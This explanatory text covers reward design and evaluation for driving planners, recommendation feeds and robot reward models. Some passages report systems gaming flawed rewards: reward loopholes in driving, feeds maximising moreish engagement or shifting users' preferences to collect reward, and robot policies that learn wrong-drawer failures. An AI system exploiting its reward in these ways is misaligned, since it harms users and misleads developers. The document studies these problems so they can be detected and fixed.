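Closed-loop simulators also distort results when they replay recorded traffic, because the other vehicles can't react. If the simulated car drives more slowly than the original driver did, the recorded vehicle behind may run into it. Tomov and colleagues therefore treat rear collisions as a sign of slow driving instead of a safety failure. DriveIRL with its filter was hit from behind in 28% of their more detailed simulations, compared with 19% for TreeIRL. Simulators can use reactive traffic instead, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are.

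On the road, other drivers do react, but the safety driver prevents the crashes that the test is meant to count. Researchers count takeovers instead, which depend on how readily the safety driver intervenes. Tomov and colleagues replayed the takeovers in simulation and found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. They argue that takeovers still reflect how safe a passenger would feel. Takeovers can also affect other measures because they often involve sudden braking. Tomov and colleagues think this braking is the main reason that DriveIRL without its filter was smoother than TreeIRL in simulation but less comfortable on the road.

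Road tests are also short. In its first outing on the Las Vegas Strip, DriveIRL with its filter drove 6.9 miles autonomously, and the safety driver took over only in areas where the rules required it. In the later test, safety drivers had to step in 13 times for unsafe driving over 87.9 miles. This version of DriveIRL had slightly fewer collisions than TreeIRL in the simulated cut-ins but 2.6 times as many safety takeovers per mile on the road, so simulation would not have predicted the final ranking.

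### Sanity checks for a driving reward

Engineers can find some faults in a reward before any car uses it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to hand-written rewards from 19 publications, ten of which they studied in detail. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning that it may have one.

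| Check | What to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Bonuses for a way of driving instead of its outcome | A bonus for staying near the lane centre, in a racing game where the best line does not |
| Preference order | Trips that the reward ranks differently from people | Seven of nine rewards ranked a crash halfway through a trip above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving still scores better than staying parked | None of the nine demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
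| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns extra reward | Driving in circles to collect a bonus for progress |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that the reward leaves out | No term for passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same thing | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Trial and error | Designers who adjusted the reward until one algorithm behaved well | All eight teams who explained their process had done this |
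| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as the discount factor or when a trip ends | Only one of the ten papers gave them all |

To illustrate the risk check, suppose a reward gives 100 points for completing a 10-kilometre trip, 50 for getting only halfway, and −500 for a crash. A crash halfway then scores −450, and staying parked scores 0. Driving and staying parked score the same when there are 4.5 successful trips for every crash. Those trips cover 45 kilometres, and the car drives another 5 before the crash, so this is one crash every 50 kilometres. A car that crashes every 60 kilometres therefore scores better than one that stays parked, even though the crash penalty is five times the bonus for completing a trip. For driving to score better only when the car averages more than 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be a million points.

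A designer might keep the penalty low on purpose, because a car that is still learning could otherwise learn to avoid it by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent the weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

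Knox and colleagues say that the same checks can partly evaluate a learned driving reward. How well they work depends on the kind of reward. Adding the same number to every candidate's score in a scene leaves DriveIRL's probabilities unchanged, so its scores can't be compared between scenes or added up over a trip. An auditor can still check the preference order within a scene, such as whether stopping behind a lorry scores higher than running into it. The risk check needs totals for whole trips, so the auditor would have to measure how often the complete planner crashes instead. TreeIRL's hand-written search reward is summed over a plan, and its penalties for small gaps are a form of shaping that the first check would flag.

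*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found no other published framework for validating driving rewards. The 2024 review also warns that nobody can search by hand for every behaviour that a reward might accidentally encourage in traffic, and it proposes generating critical scenes automatically as a first step. Developers could also test a reward on the trajectories that experts rated for WOD-E2E, as long as they did not train it on those ratings. Each scene with unequal ratings supplies at least two pairs in which a sound reward should be higher for the trajectory that experts rated higher.

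## Learning what users value in a recommendation feed

A recommendation feed gets most of its feedback implicitly, from clicks, likes and viewing time, and very little from direct answers about what people enjoyed. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a short-video platform that shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views. People respond to fewer than 2% of these questionnaires, so the platform gets less than one response for every 10,000 views.

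Recommender systems, the programs that choose and order the items in a feed, learn mostly from behaviour, but this behaviour only shows how people reacted to what the system showed them. Suppose an app shows someone 90 football clips and 10 cookery clips, and the person watches 30 of the football clips and 8 of the cookery clips. Football gets nearly four times as many views, even though the person watched 80% of the cookery clips and only 33% of the football clips. Dividing views by the number of clips shown corrects for this difference in exposure, but the records still contain nothing about the woodworking videos that the app never offered.

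### When more engagement means less value

Even a free choice can misrepresent what a user values. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees a guest empty the bowl may refill it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. The Boltzmann model treats overeating as a random error that averages out over many observations. If impulse always pushes people towards the chips, more observations make the host more confident in the mistaken belief that the guest wants a refill.

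In their model, a person views items one at a time. While the person still wants to be there, each item has an average value v, and it costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the person wants to continue with probability q, which they call the span. Once the person has had enough, further items are worth nothing, but each one tempts the person into viewing another with probability p. They call p the moreishness of the content. On average:

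Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value to the person = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p · W/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session that the person wants and the second covers the part that impulse adds. Someone who expects a visit to have negative value doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results look like this:

| Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Value to the person |
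|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0, because the person stays away | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A platform can't tell from session length alone whether a change to its feed helps or harms the person using it. Raising moreishness from 0 to 0.8 lengthens sessions from 5 items to 9 but cuts the value to the person from 5 to 1, and raising it slightly further makes the person quit without warning. Raising the span to 0.9 also lengthens sessions, from 5 items to 10, but doubles the value.

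Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must be either more moreish than the best content or longer in span but less valuable per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is also close to the best policy for users.

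Surveys can help a platform find out which situation it is in. If people say they wanted to view 5 items but viewed 9, the 4 extra items imply a moreishness of 0.8. A platform can also compare satisfaction ratings across sessions of different lengths. Ratings that rise with length and then fall suggest that the content is valuable but also very moreish. Reducing unwanted time to zero isn't a sensible goal by itself, because unwanted time would also be zero if people never opened the app.

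Some of this theory's assumptions are generous. It treats considered preferences as the person's real ones and assumes that people correctly predict what an average visit is worth to them. Someone who always underestimates how long they will stay could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people want the tweets that engagement-based ranking selects on Twitter, now called X. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then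 answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

The table shows how the engagement-based selection differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation among the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
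| Readers' feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. But users reported liking the posts it selected only slightly more overall, and they liked the political posts it selected less. The comparison controls for whom people follow, so following angry accounts can't fully explain the extra anger in the engagement-based feed.

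Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same twenty or so tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want more like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

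Some of the hostility in a feed is there because users want it, even on reflection, so a platform that wants less of it has to make that a separate goal. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets in favour of those without out-group hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

The results for this third timeline could overstate what a live system would achieve, because the timeline uses each person's actual answers, which a live system would have to predict. They could also understate it, because the timeline was drawn from a pool of only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, and the pool may have included few civil tweets from opponents. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

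Platforms can also ask people about their interests in advance. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) run a live service that emails subscribers personalised selections of Associated Press articles, which they describe in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*. Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics, and the service combines these ratings with a model of what they click. The team found no clear way to weight the ratings against the click model. Few standard offline metrics measure whether recommendations match the interests people state, so the team still relies largely on inspecting the recommendations.

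### From one survey question to a ranking

In 2026, Meta described a system that uses survey answers to rank short videos in Facebook Reels. It works in four steps.

1. Each day, the app picks viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Meta weights the answers to correct for uneven sampling and for differences between people who respond and people who don't.
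3. It converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. Most of the work is already done, because the small model takes the main ranking model's predictions, such as the chance of a like, as its inputs. It also uses some new features of the user and the video.
4. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with a low one move down.

The third step makes thousands of answers a day useful on a platform with billions of views. The small model only has to learn which combinations of predicted behaviour go with a real interest, rather than learn what people like from scratch.

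Meta compared the small model with the rule of thumb it had used before to judge people's interests.

| Measure | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that people reported a match for about 39% of videos, so always predicting "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The survey model is clearly better than that, but more than a third of its predicted matches are wrong, which is a good reason to keep the boost small.

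Meta also ran an A/B test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of its content rules fell by 0.34%. The ratings are new answers from real people, so they are much better evidence than a higher score from the model itself. But people were answering the same question that Meta trained the model on, so their ratings can't reveal a problem that the question doesn't cover.

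### Who answers the survey

Weighting survey answers matters because satisfied people may be more willing to respond. Suppose an app surveys 100,000 people, half of whom are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied people and 1% of the dissatisfied people respond, the app receives 1,000 satisfied answers and 500 dissatisfied ones, so 67% of the answers are satisfied. To correct for the difference in response rates, an analyst weights each answer by one divided by the probability that the person responds. Each satisfied answer then counts for 1/0.02 = 50 people and each dissatisfied one for 1/0.01 = 100, which gives the true split of 50,000 people on each side.

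Nobody knows how response rates vary with satisfaction, because the app doesn't know how satisfied the people who didn't respond were. In *Retentive Relevance*, a study of survey questions at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead estimated each person's chance of responding from traits such as age, region, activity and time on the platform. They then weighted the answers until respondents and non-respondents had similar traits.

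Weighting survey answers by user traits corrects for who responds if those traits explain the difference in satisfaction between respondents and other users. For example, suppose half the users are heavy users, of whom 80% are satisfied and 2% respond, and the other half are light users, of whom 20% are satisfied and 1% respond. In the raw answers, 60% are satisfied. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate, 50 for heavy users and 100 for light users, gives the true figure of 50%. But if satisfied users in each group are twice as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones, the weighted figure is still biased. Respondents can therefore match all users on these traits after weighting and still differ in satisfaction. The same problem affects the thumbs-up buttons in chat products, which only some users press.

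Weighting also can't recover answers that the survey had no chance to collect. Li and colleagues show their questionnaire only after someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached its halfway point. This ensures people have seen enough to judge but leaves out most videos that they skipped immediately. Bakhshi and colleagues asked about skipped videos as well.

If its budget allows, an app should follow up with a random sample of people who ignored the survey, for example by sending a reminder or offering a small payment. If their answers differ from those of initial respondents with the same traits, weighting by those traits does not fully correct for nonresponse.

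### Which question to ask

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked each question separately, and people answered immediately after a video. To compare the questions, they trained a model to predict whether a person would return the next day, first from behaviour and background alone and then with one survey answer added.

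| Question | Answers | Accuracy of predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | – | 78.0% |
| How well does the video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Was the video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Among people with little recorded activity, it raised accuracy from 73.0% to 76.0%. Some of this gain may reflect the person more than the video, since someone who opens the app every morning may answer "likely" whatever they have just watched.

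Meta uses the question about interests for Reels, where it did improve retention, the rate at which people keep coming back. The two results are compatible because one answer about one video may add little to a forecast of what a person will do tomorrow, even if a model built from many such answers improves the choice of every video the person sees.

There is a reasonable case that the intention to return measures the user's good rather than the platform's, though this is harder to settle. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users decide whether to visit based on considered preference, but impulse can prolong the visit, so returning is better evidence of value than staying. Bakhshi and colleagues found that when they used predicted answers to adjust the ranking, people reported content and chose "not interested" less often, which is hard to explain if the videos were merely more addictive.

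The wording of the question supports the other reading, because it asks people to predict what they will do, and someone can correctly predict a habit they would like to break. A video that solves a problem completely, such as how to fix a dripping tap, may be very valuable and give no reason to come back. The study favours the question because it predicts retention, which is what the platform wants. "Worth your time" fails by that standard, but it could still be the better measure of a video's value to the viewer.

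Even in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a return shows only that a visit has positive value. In the example above, the person comes back whether a visit is worth 5 or 1. Intention to return is therefore a reasonable measure of whether people will stay with a platform, but a weak measure of how much they benefit from it. A platform that cares about both should ask both questions and look closely at videos that score well on one and badly on the other.

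### Training on scarce answers

Meta's small model runs alongside the main ranking model. Li and colleagues, mostly researchers at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, wanted survey answers to change the main model itself. If they simply mixed the answers into its training data, the far more numerous clicks and views would outweigh them.

The survey answers therefore train a separate, small network. The main model learns from pairs of videos ranked by users' behaviour, and the small network learns from pairs in which one video got a better survey answer. Both use the Bradley–Terry formula, and neither kind of data can directly change the model trained on the other. An additional training term pushes the main model to separate satisfying videos from unsatisfying ones more clearly than the small network does. Both models keep learning as new answers arrive, but only the main model ranks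 the live feed.

To check the questionnaire, Li and colleagues showed that people who said they were satisfied also watched and interacted more than usual, which rules out random answers. But researchers ask people because their behaviour may be misleading, so the most useful answers are those that differ from what their behaviour suggests.

*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, looks for such disagreements without asking more survey questions. It gives more weight in training to videos on which different kinds of behaviour conflict, such as those that people watch to the end but don't like or share. The model also estimates its own uncertainty about each video. Across 3 million samples, this uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between what behaviour and survey answers implied. A platform that can ask only a limited number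 of survey questions can therefore use conflicting behaviour to help choose which videos to ask about.

### Inferring satisfaction without asking

Some researchers try to recover satisfaction from behaviour alone. *MTRec* (2025) treats the user as the demonstrator in an IRL problem. It assumes that people act to maximise their total satisfaction over time, which it calls mental reward, and infers that reward from the items they click and skip. The idea has some appeal because later behaviour can correct the impression left by an earlier click. Someone who opens a story because of its headline and dislikes it will probably avoid similar stories afterwards.

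But the method assumes that people choose what they value, which rules out the conflict in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. IRL would infer that a guest who keeps eating chips against their own wishes loves chips. The usual limits on identifying a reward also apply. *MTRec* calls direct evaluation of the learned reward "almost impossible", since nobody has recorded the true one. The indirect evidence is that inferred rewards fall during a session, as they would if people got tired, and that some clicks have low inferred rewards. People could have regretted those clicks, but the low rewards could also be model errors.

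In a seven-day live test, average viewing time rose by about 7%. This is a large gain for the platform, but it doesn't show whether the recommended content was better or just harder to stop watching. Asking a few thousand users whether they were satisfied would have been a much stronger test.

Pinterest, where people save images to collections, takes a less ambitious approach. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for early behaviour that predicts who will become a regular user. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% were active on at least three days in each of the next two.

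Clicks seemed to predict this change, but the relationship turned negative once the researchers controlled for how many images each person had seen, much as football lost its lead in the clips example. Saving images and exploring related ones remained good signs. Wang and colleagues used these findings to design three kinds of downstream reward, which credit or penalise a recommendation for what happens after it.

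- The reward for deeper sessions is a discounted sum of later actions such as saves and downloads.
- The negative reward penalises images that people open and close almost at once, without doing anything useful afterwards.
- The reward for new interests gives credit when someone engages with an image unlike anything in their established interests.

These rewards arrive within a session, so there is far more data for them than for retention. But the evidence behind them is mostly correlational. For example, people who save more images may return because they are planning a wedding, in which case a feed that persuades other people to save more may not make them return.

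### What an A/B test can miss

An A/B test deals with this last problem by assigning people to a feed at random. If one group returns more often, the feed is the likely cause. All of these systems went through live tests, but the tests measured different things.

| System | Test | Change in behaviour | Change in what users said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Reels model | Over 10 million users, length not given | Engagement +5.2% | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% |
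| Bakhshi and colleagues | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.030% | "Not interested" −2.6% |
| Li and colleagues, two parts of the app | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% | Satisfied +0.93% and +0.53% |
| Shao and colleagues, two starting models | 7 days, 5% of traffic each | Watch time +0.03% and +0.22% | Not reported |
| *MTRec* | 7 days | Viewing time +7% | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, deeper sessions | 3–4 weeks, 1.5% of traffic | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.36% | Not reported |

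*Retentive Relevance* reports its changes in percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but only a percentage makes sense for a count such as sessions per user. Tests this large can detect very small effects. For someone who opens an app ten times a day, a 0.030% increase in sessions is about one extra visit a year.

Averages can also hide harm to some users. When Wang and colleagues first tried the negative reward, they penalised every image that people closed within one second. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less regular users became less active and returned less often. These users often decide faster, so the reward penalised images they had found useful. After Wang and colleagues cut the limit to half a second for these users, the trends over a month were positive for both them and more regular users. The first version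 had also moved activity from other parts of Pinterest to the home feed, which would have looked like a gain in a test of the home feed alone.

Some effects take longer to appear than any of these tests last. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, raising moreishness to 0.8 makes sessions 80% longer, which would look like a success in a one-week test. But people may take months to notice that they regret the time and delete the app. Platforms can look for this by keeping a small group on the old feed for a year or more and asking both this group and users of the new feed how much time they wanted to spend.

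A longer test still won't show how creators respond to a new ranking. While only 5% of users have it, creators have little reason to change what they make, and users with and without it see items from the same supply. Once everyone has it, creators compete to rank highly. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can attract engagement either by improving their work or by using tricks that users dislike. It proves that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending items at random from those they would accept, and can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. These results depend on the model's assumptions about creators' costs and users' tastes, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

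The feed may also change what people want. Suppose someone values woodworking videos at 4 and celebrity gossip at 1, and after a year of gossip these values have swapped. A survey will now find that the person is happy with a feed full of gossip, and a reward model trained on the answers will recommend more of it. The feed has become much worse by the person's original values. A long enough A/B test can detect that the two groups now want different things, but it can't determine which values should count.

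Evidence that feeds cause such changes is mixed. Milli and colleagues found that tweets from the engagement-based ranking made people feel worse about their political opponents immediately after reading them. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on political polarisation. That experiment couldn't measure how rankings affect what everyone else posts.

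A system that optimises long-term rewards has a particular incentive to cause these changes, because it can collect more reward by making people easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) proposes using past interactions to predict, before launch, how a new recommender would change people's preferences, and penalising changes outside a range that the designers consider safe. Designers could base that range on how preferences would develop without the recommender's influence. In simulations, the method avoided manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement. On a real platform, however, the past interactions come from people already influenced by an earlier recommender, so designers would have to estimate how preferences develop without that influence, having never observed it.

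## Teaching household robots to judge whether a task is done

Nearly everyone can agree on whether a drawer is open or a towel is folded. The difficulty in training household robots is getting that judgement often enough. A robot that learns by practice may need dozens or hundreds of attempts at each task, and every attempt needs a score. If a person supplies the scores, they have to stay for the whole session.

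Engineers can write a scoring rule instead, but rules for housework get long. The T-shirt-folding rule in *ALOE* (2026) penalises the robot if it grasps nothing or several layers at once, keeps shaking the shirt, folds it before flattening it, flattens it again halfway through, hits the table or runs out of time. A person or a program still has to detect each of these faults, and a different task, such as clearing a table, needs a different list.

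Researchers have therefore begun to train reward models that can score attempts at many tasks. Most start from a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and already recognises ordinary objects.

### A score from 1 to 5

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two models of this kind, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model takes a video of one attempt and the instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and scores the final state.

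| Score | State at the end of the video |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the instruction has changed |
| 2 | There is a small change towards the goal |
| 3 | There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are missing |
| 4 | Only one minor requirement is missing |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

Researchers compared three ways of labelling attempts at three simulated tasks. The simulator labelled attempts as success or failure, as progress from 0 to 1, or as progress in five levels. The researchers trained a vision-language model to predict each kind of label, then trained policies on its predictions. Policies trained on either kind of progress score did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, while policies trained on the predicted success labels did much worse, so the researchers chose a progress scale.

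The true reward in this experiment was a success label, so an accurate yes-or-no reward is good enough. A likely reason for the difference is that a wrong yes-or-no answer is always off by the whole scale, while a wrong progress score may be off by only one level. Lee and colleagues chose five progress levels over a continuous score because people can label the levels more consistently.

### Making failures out of successes

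A reward model has to recognise failure, but most robot recordings show success. Lee and colleagues took most of their videos from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. They gave all of these videos a score of 5, so a model trained only on them could get every answer right by always answering 5. A second source, RoboArena, includes real failures that people scored for progress, but it covers only one type of robot.

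They therefore turned successful videos into examples of failure by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. Suppose a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. The shelf and cleaning instructions below are based on examples from the paper, but the other rows and the exact scores are illustrative.

| Instruction | Video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Put the pepper in the pot | Complete | 5 |
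| Put the pepper in the pot with its stem pointing up | Complete, with the pepper on its side | 4 |
| Put the pepper on the shelf | Complete | 2 |
| Clean the pot | Complete | 1 |
| Put the pepper in the pot | Ends with the pepper in the air above the pot | 3 |
| Put the pepper in the pot | Ends as the gripper reaches the pepper | 1 |

The first four rows share a video, so a model needs the instruction to score them correctly. It also needs the video, because the first row and the last two share an instruction.

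The language model GPT-5 mini described each video and planned a different failure for each score from 1 to 4, and a smaller model wrote the new instructions. GPT-5 mini then checked the results and rejected any with the wrong score, such as a shortened video in which the pepper was already in the pot. This process is too slow to run while a robot practises, so Lee and colleagues used its output to train the faster RoboReward models. Including the RoboArena recordings, the training set had 45,072 examples.

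The main weakness is that the robot in the altered examples never fumbles. It either does a different task well or stops partway through the right one.

### Does a more accurate score train a better robot?

Lee and colleagues saved their reward model at several stages of its training. They measured each version's average error on attempts not used in its training, then used each version to train policies. Across three simulated tasks, the versions' accuracy correlated with the policies' success at r = 0.83.

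This is a much closer link than Metz and colleagues found in their simulated control tasks, possibly because RoboReward gives a single score at the end of an attempt, so potential shaping can't change the rewards for individual steps. But the versions were mostly the same model at different stages, so the result doesn't show that two different reward models with equal average error are equally safe to train on.

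Lee and colleagues then tested 22 models on 2,831 real-robot episodes whose scores people had checked. The table gives the average error in points for some of the models.

| Model | All 23 subsets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the weakest | 1.607 | 1.443 |

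For comparison, a model that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 points on average if the true scores were evenly spread. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The overall figure mostly measures performance on manufactured failures. It gives all 23 subsets equal weight, although RoboArena alone supplies 1,000 of the episodes. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without manufactured failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena fell slightly, from 0.806 to 0.797. Manufactured failures help a model recognise similar failures on many robots, but on this evidence they don't help it recognise the real failures of a robot it already has data for.

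The real-robot trials are a better test because the failures came from the robot's own practice. Lee and colleagues started with a policy that rarely succeeded at two tasks, trained it separately with each of three sources of reward, and ran 20 trials of each resulting policy.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
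| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward closed much of the gap to human scoring. With only 20 trials, the remaining differences from the human-trained policies could be due to chance, but its lead over Gemini on the monkey task (10 successes to 2) probably isn't.

Gemini made mistakes that a person would easily catch. It gave a score of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, 2 to one that opened it, and 5 to one that ended with the monkey hovering above the towel. Its written description of the closed-drawer video included a grasp and a pull that never happened.

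### Comparing whole attempts

RoboReward gives one score per attempt, but a robot can learn faster if it gets a reward at every step. The easiest way to label each frame of a successful demonstration is by elapsed time, so that the frame halfway through gets 0.5. This doesn't work for failed attempts, in which the robot may make progress, stall and then undo some of what it has done.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, kept these time-based labels for demonstrations but added comparisons between whole trajectories. Nobody has to say how much progress a failed attempt made, only that a successful one was better. They built a dataset of just over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, plus some human videos, and formed pairs in three ways:

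- They paired a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts to which people had given different progress scores.
- They paired an attempt at the instructed task with an attempt at a different one, which gets zero progress.
- They paired a clip of a demonstration with a version that runs partly backwards. If the clip covers seconds 2 to 8 of a ten-second demonstration, its labels rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The altered version might then play back to second 5, with its labels falling to 0.5.

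The model, called Robometer, takes both videos at once and predicts which is better. When Liang and colleagues instead scored each video separately and applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the scores, the model became much worse at ranking attempts. During robot training, Robometer receives only one video and outputs how far the task has progressed and the probability that it is done. The comparisons are used only to train the network that produces these numbers.

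To measure what the comparisons added, Liang and colleagues tested three versions on robots and scenes outside the training data. The ranking score is the share of pairs of attempts that a version ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly.

| Training data | Ranking score | Gap between successes and failures | Correlation with time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
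| Comparisons added, without failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Failed attempts added as well | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

The last column reports a common test of progress models, which would have shown none of the improvement. A model can give steadily rising scores to good attempts and still give nearly the same scores to bad ones.

Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to train a robot arm to move a bowl from a crowded dish rack to the table. Success rose from 20% to 85% after 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes of practice, compared with 55% with RoboReward 4B. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%. Success stayed at 20% with RoboReward, because it often gave the top score when the corn landed near the pot instead of in it.

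In the bowl task, 45 of RoboReward's 51 success judgements were wrong, while all 18 of Robometer's were right. This is partly because Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to score finished attempts, but Liang and colleagues also used it to decide when an attempt was finished. That requires repeated checks, and each one can be wrong. If a model wrongly reports success in 2% of checks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 30 checks is about 45%.

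### When success and failure rise together

Robometer's perfect record with the bowl did not carry over to a chest of similar drawers. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
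|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's true measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The problem also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per method, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for the policies trained on true completion.

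A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. A standard accuracy check would also have looked good, because Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot had achieved very little. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

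The Boltzmann formula helps explain why both outcomes become more common. When training also penalises a policy for moving far from where it started, the ideal result multiplies each outcome's original share by exp(k × score), then rescales the shares to add up to 1. A weaker penalty gives a larger k. Suppose k is 3, and successes score 0.6, wrong-drawer attempts 0.5 and all other failures 0.1.

| Outcome | Share before | Share after |
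|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 44% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 24% |
| Other failure | 65% | 32% |

The reward model ranks the outcomes correctly, but wrong-drawer failures increase because they replace attempts that score lower. A failure becomes more common if it scores above the attempts it can replace. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three block arrangements would lead a robot to stack the wrong block more often after training. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%. It did not increase such failures in the other two.

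They also found a fix, which was to re-render the video of each attempt before scoring it, with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. An attempt that opens the wrong drawer then seems to achieve nothing. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. Re-rendering is simple in a simulator but would be harder with video from a real kitchen.

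### Learning from scratch

A general reward model may be much less useful to an untrained robot than to the real-robot policies above, which already succeeded some of the time before practice began. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks. Average success was 8.1% with RoboReward and 4.4% with Robometer, compared with 8.8% with a reward given only when the task was complete.

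Zhang and colleagues' own method reached 49.0%. A language model splits the task into steps and writes code that rewards progress within each one, and a vision-language model only checks whether the current step is complete. They conclude that vision-language models are better at checking steps than at estimating overall progress. But the code also used the exact positions of objects in the simulator, which the other reward models didn't have. A reward given only for completing each step reached 11.8%, so much of the advantage probably came from the code.

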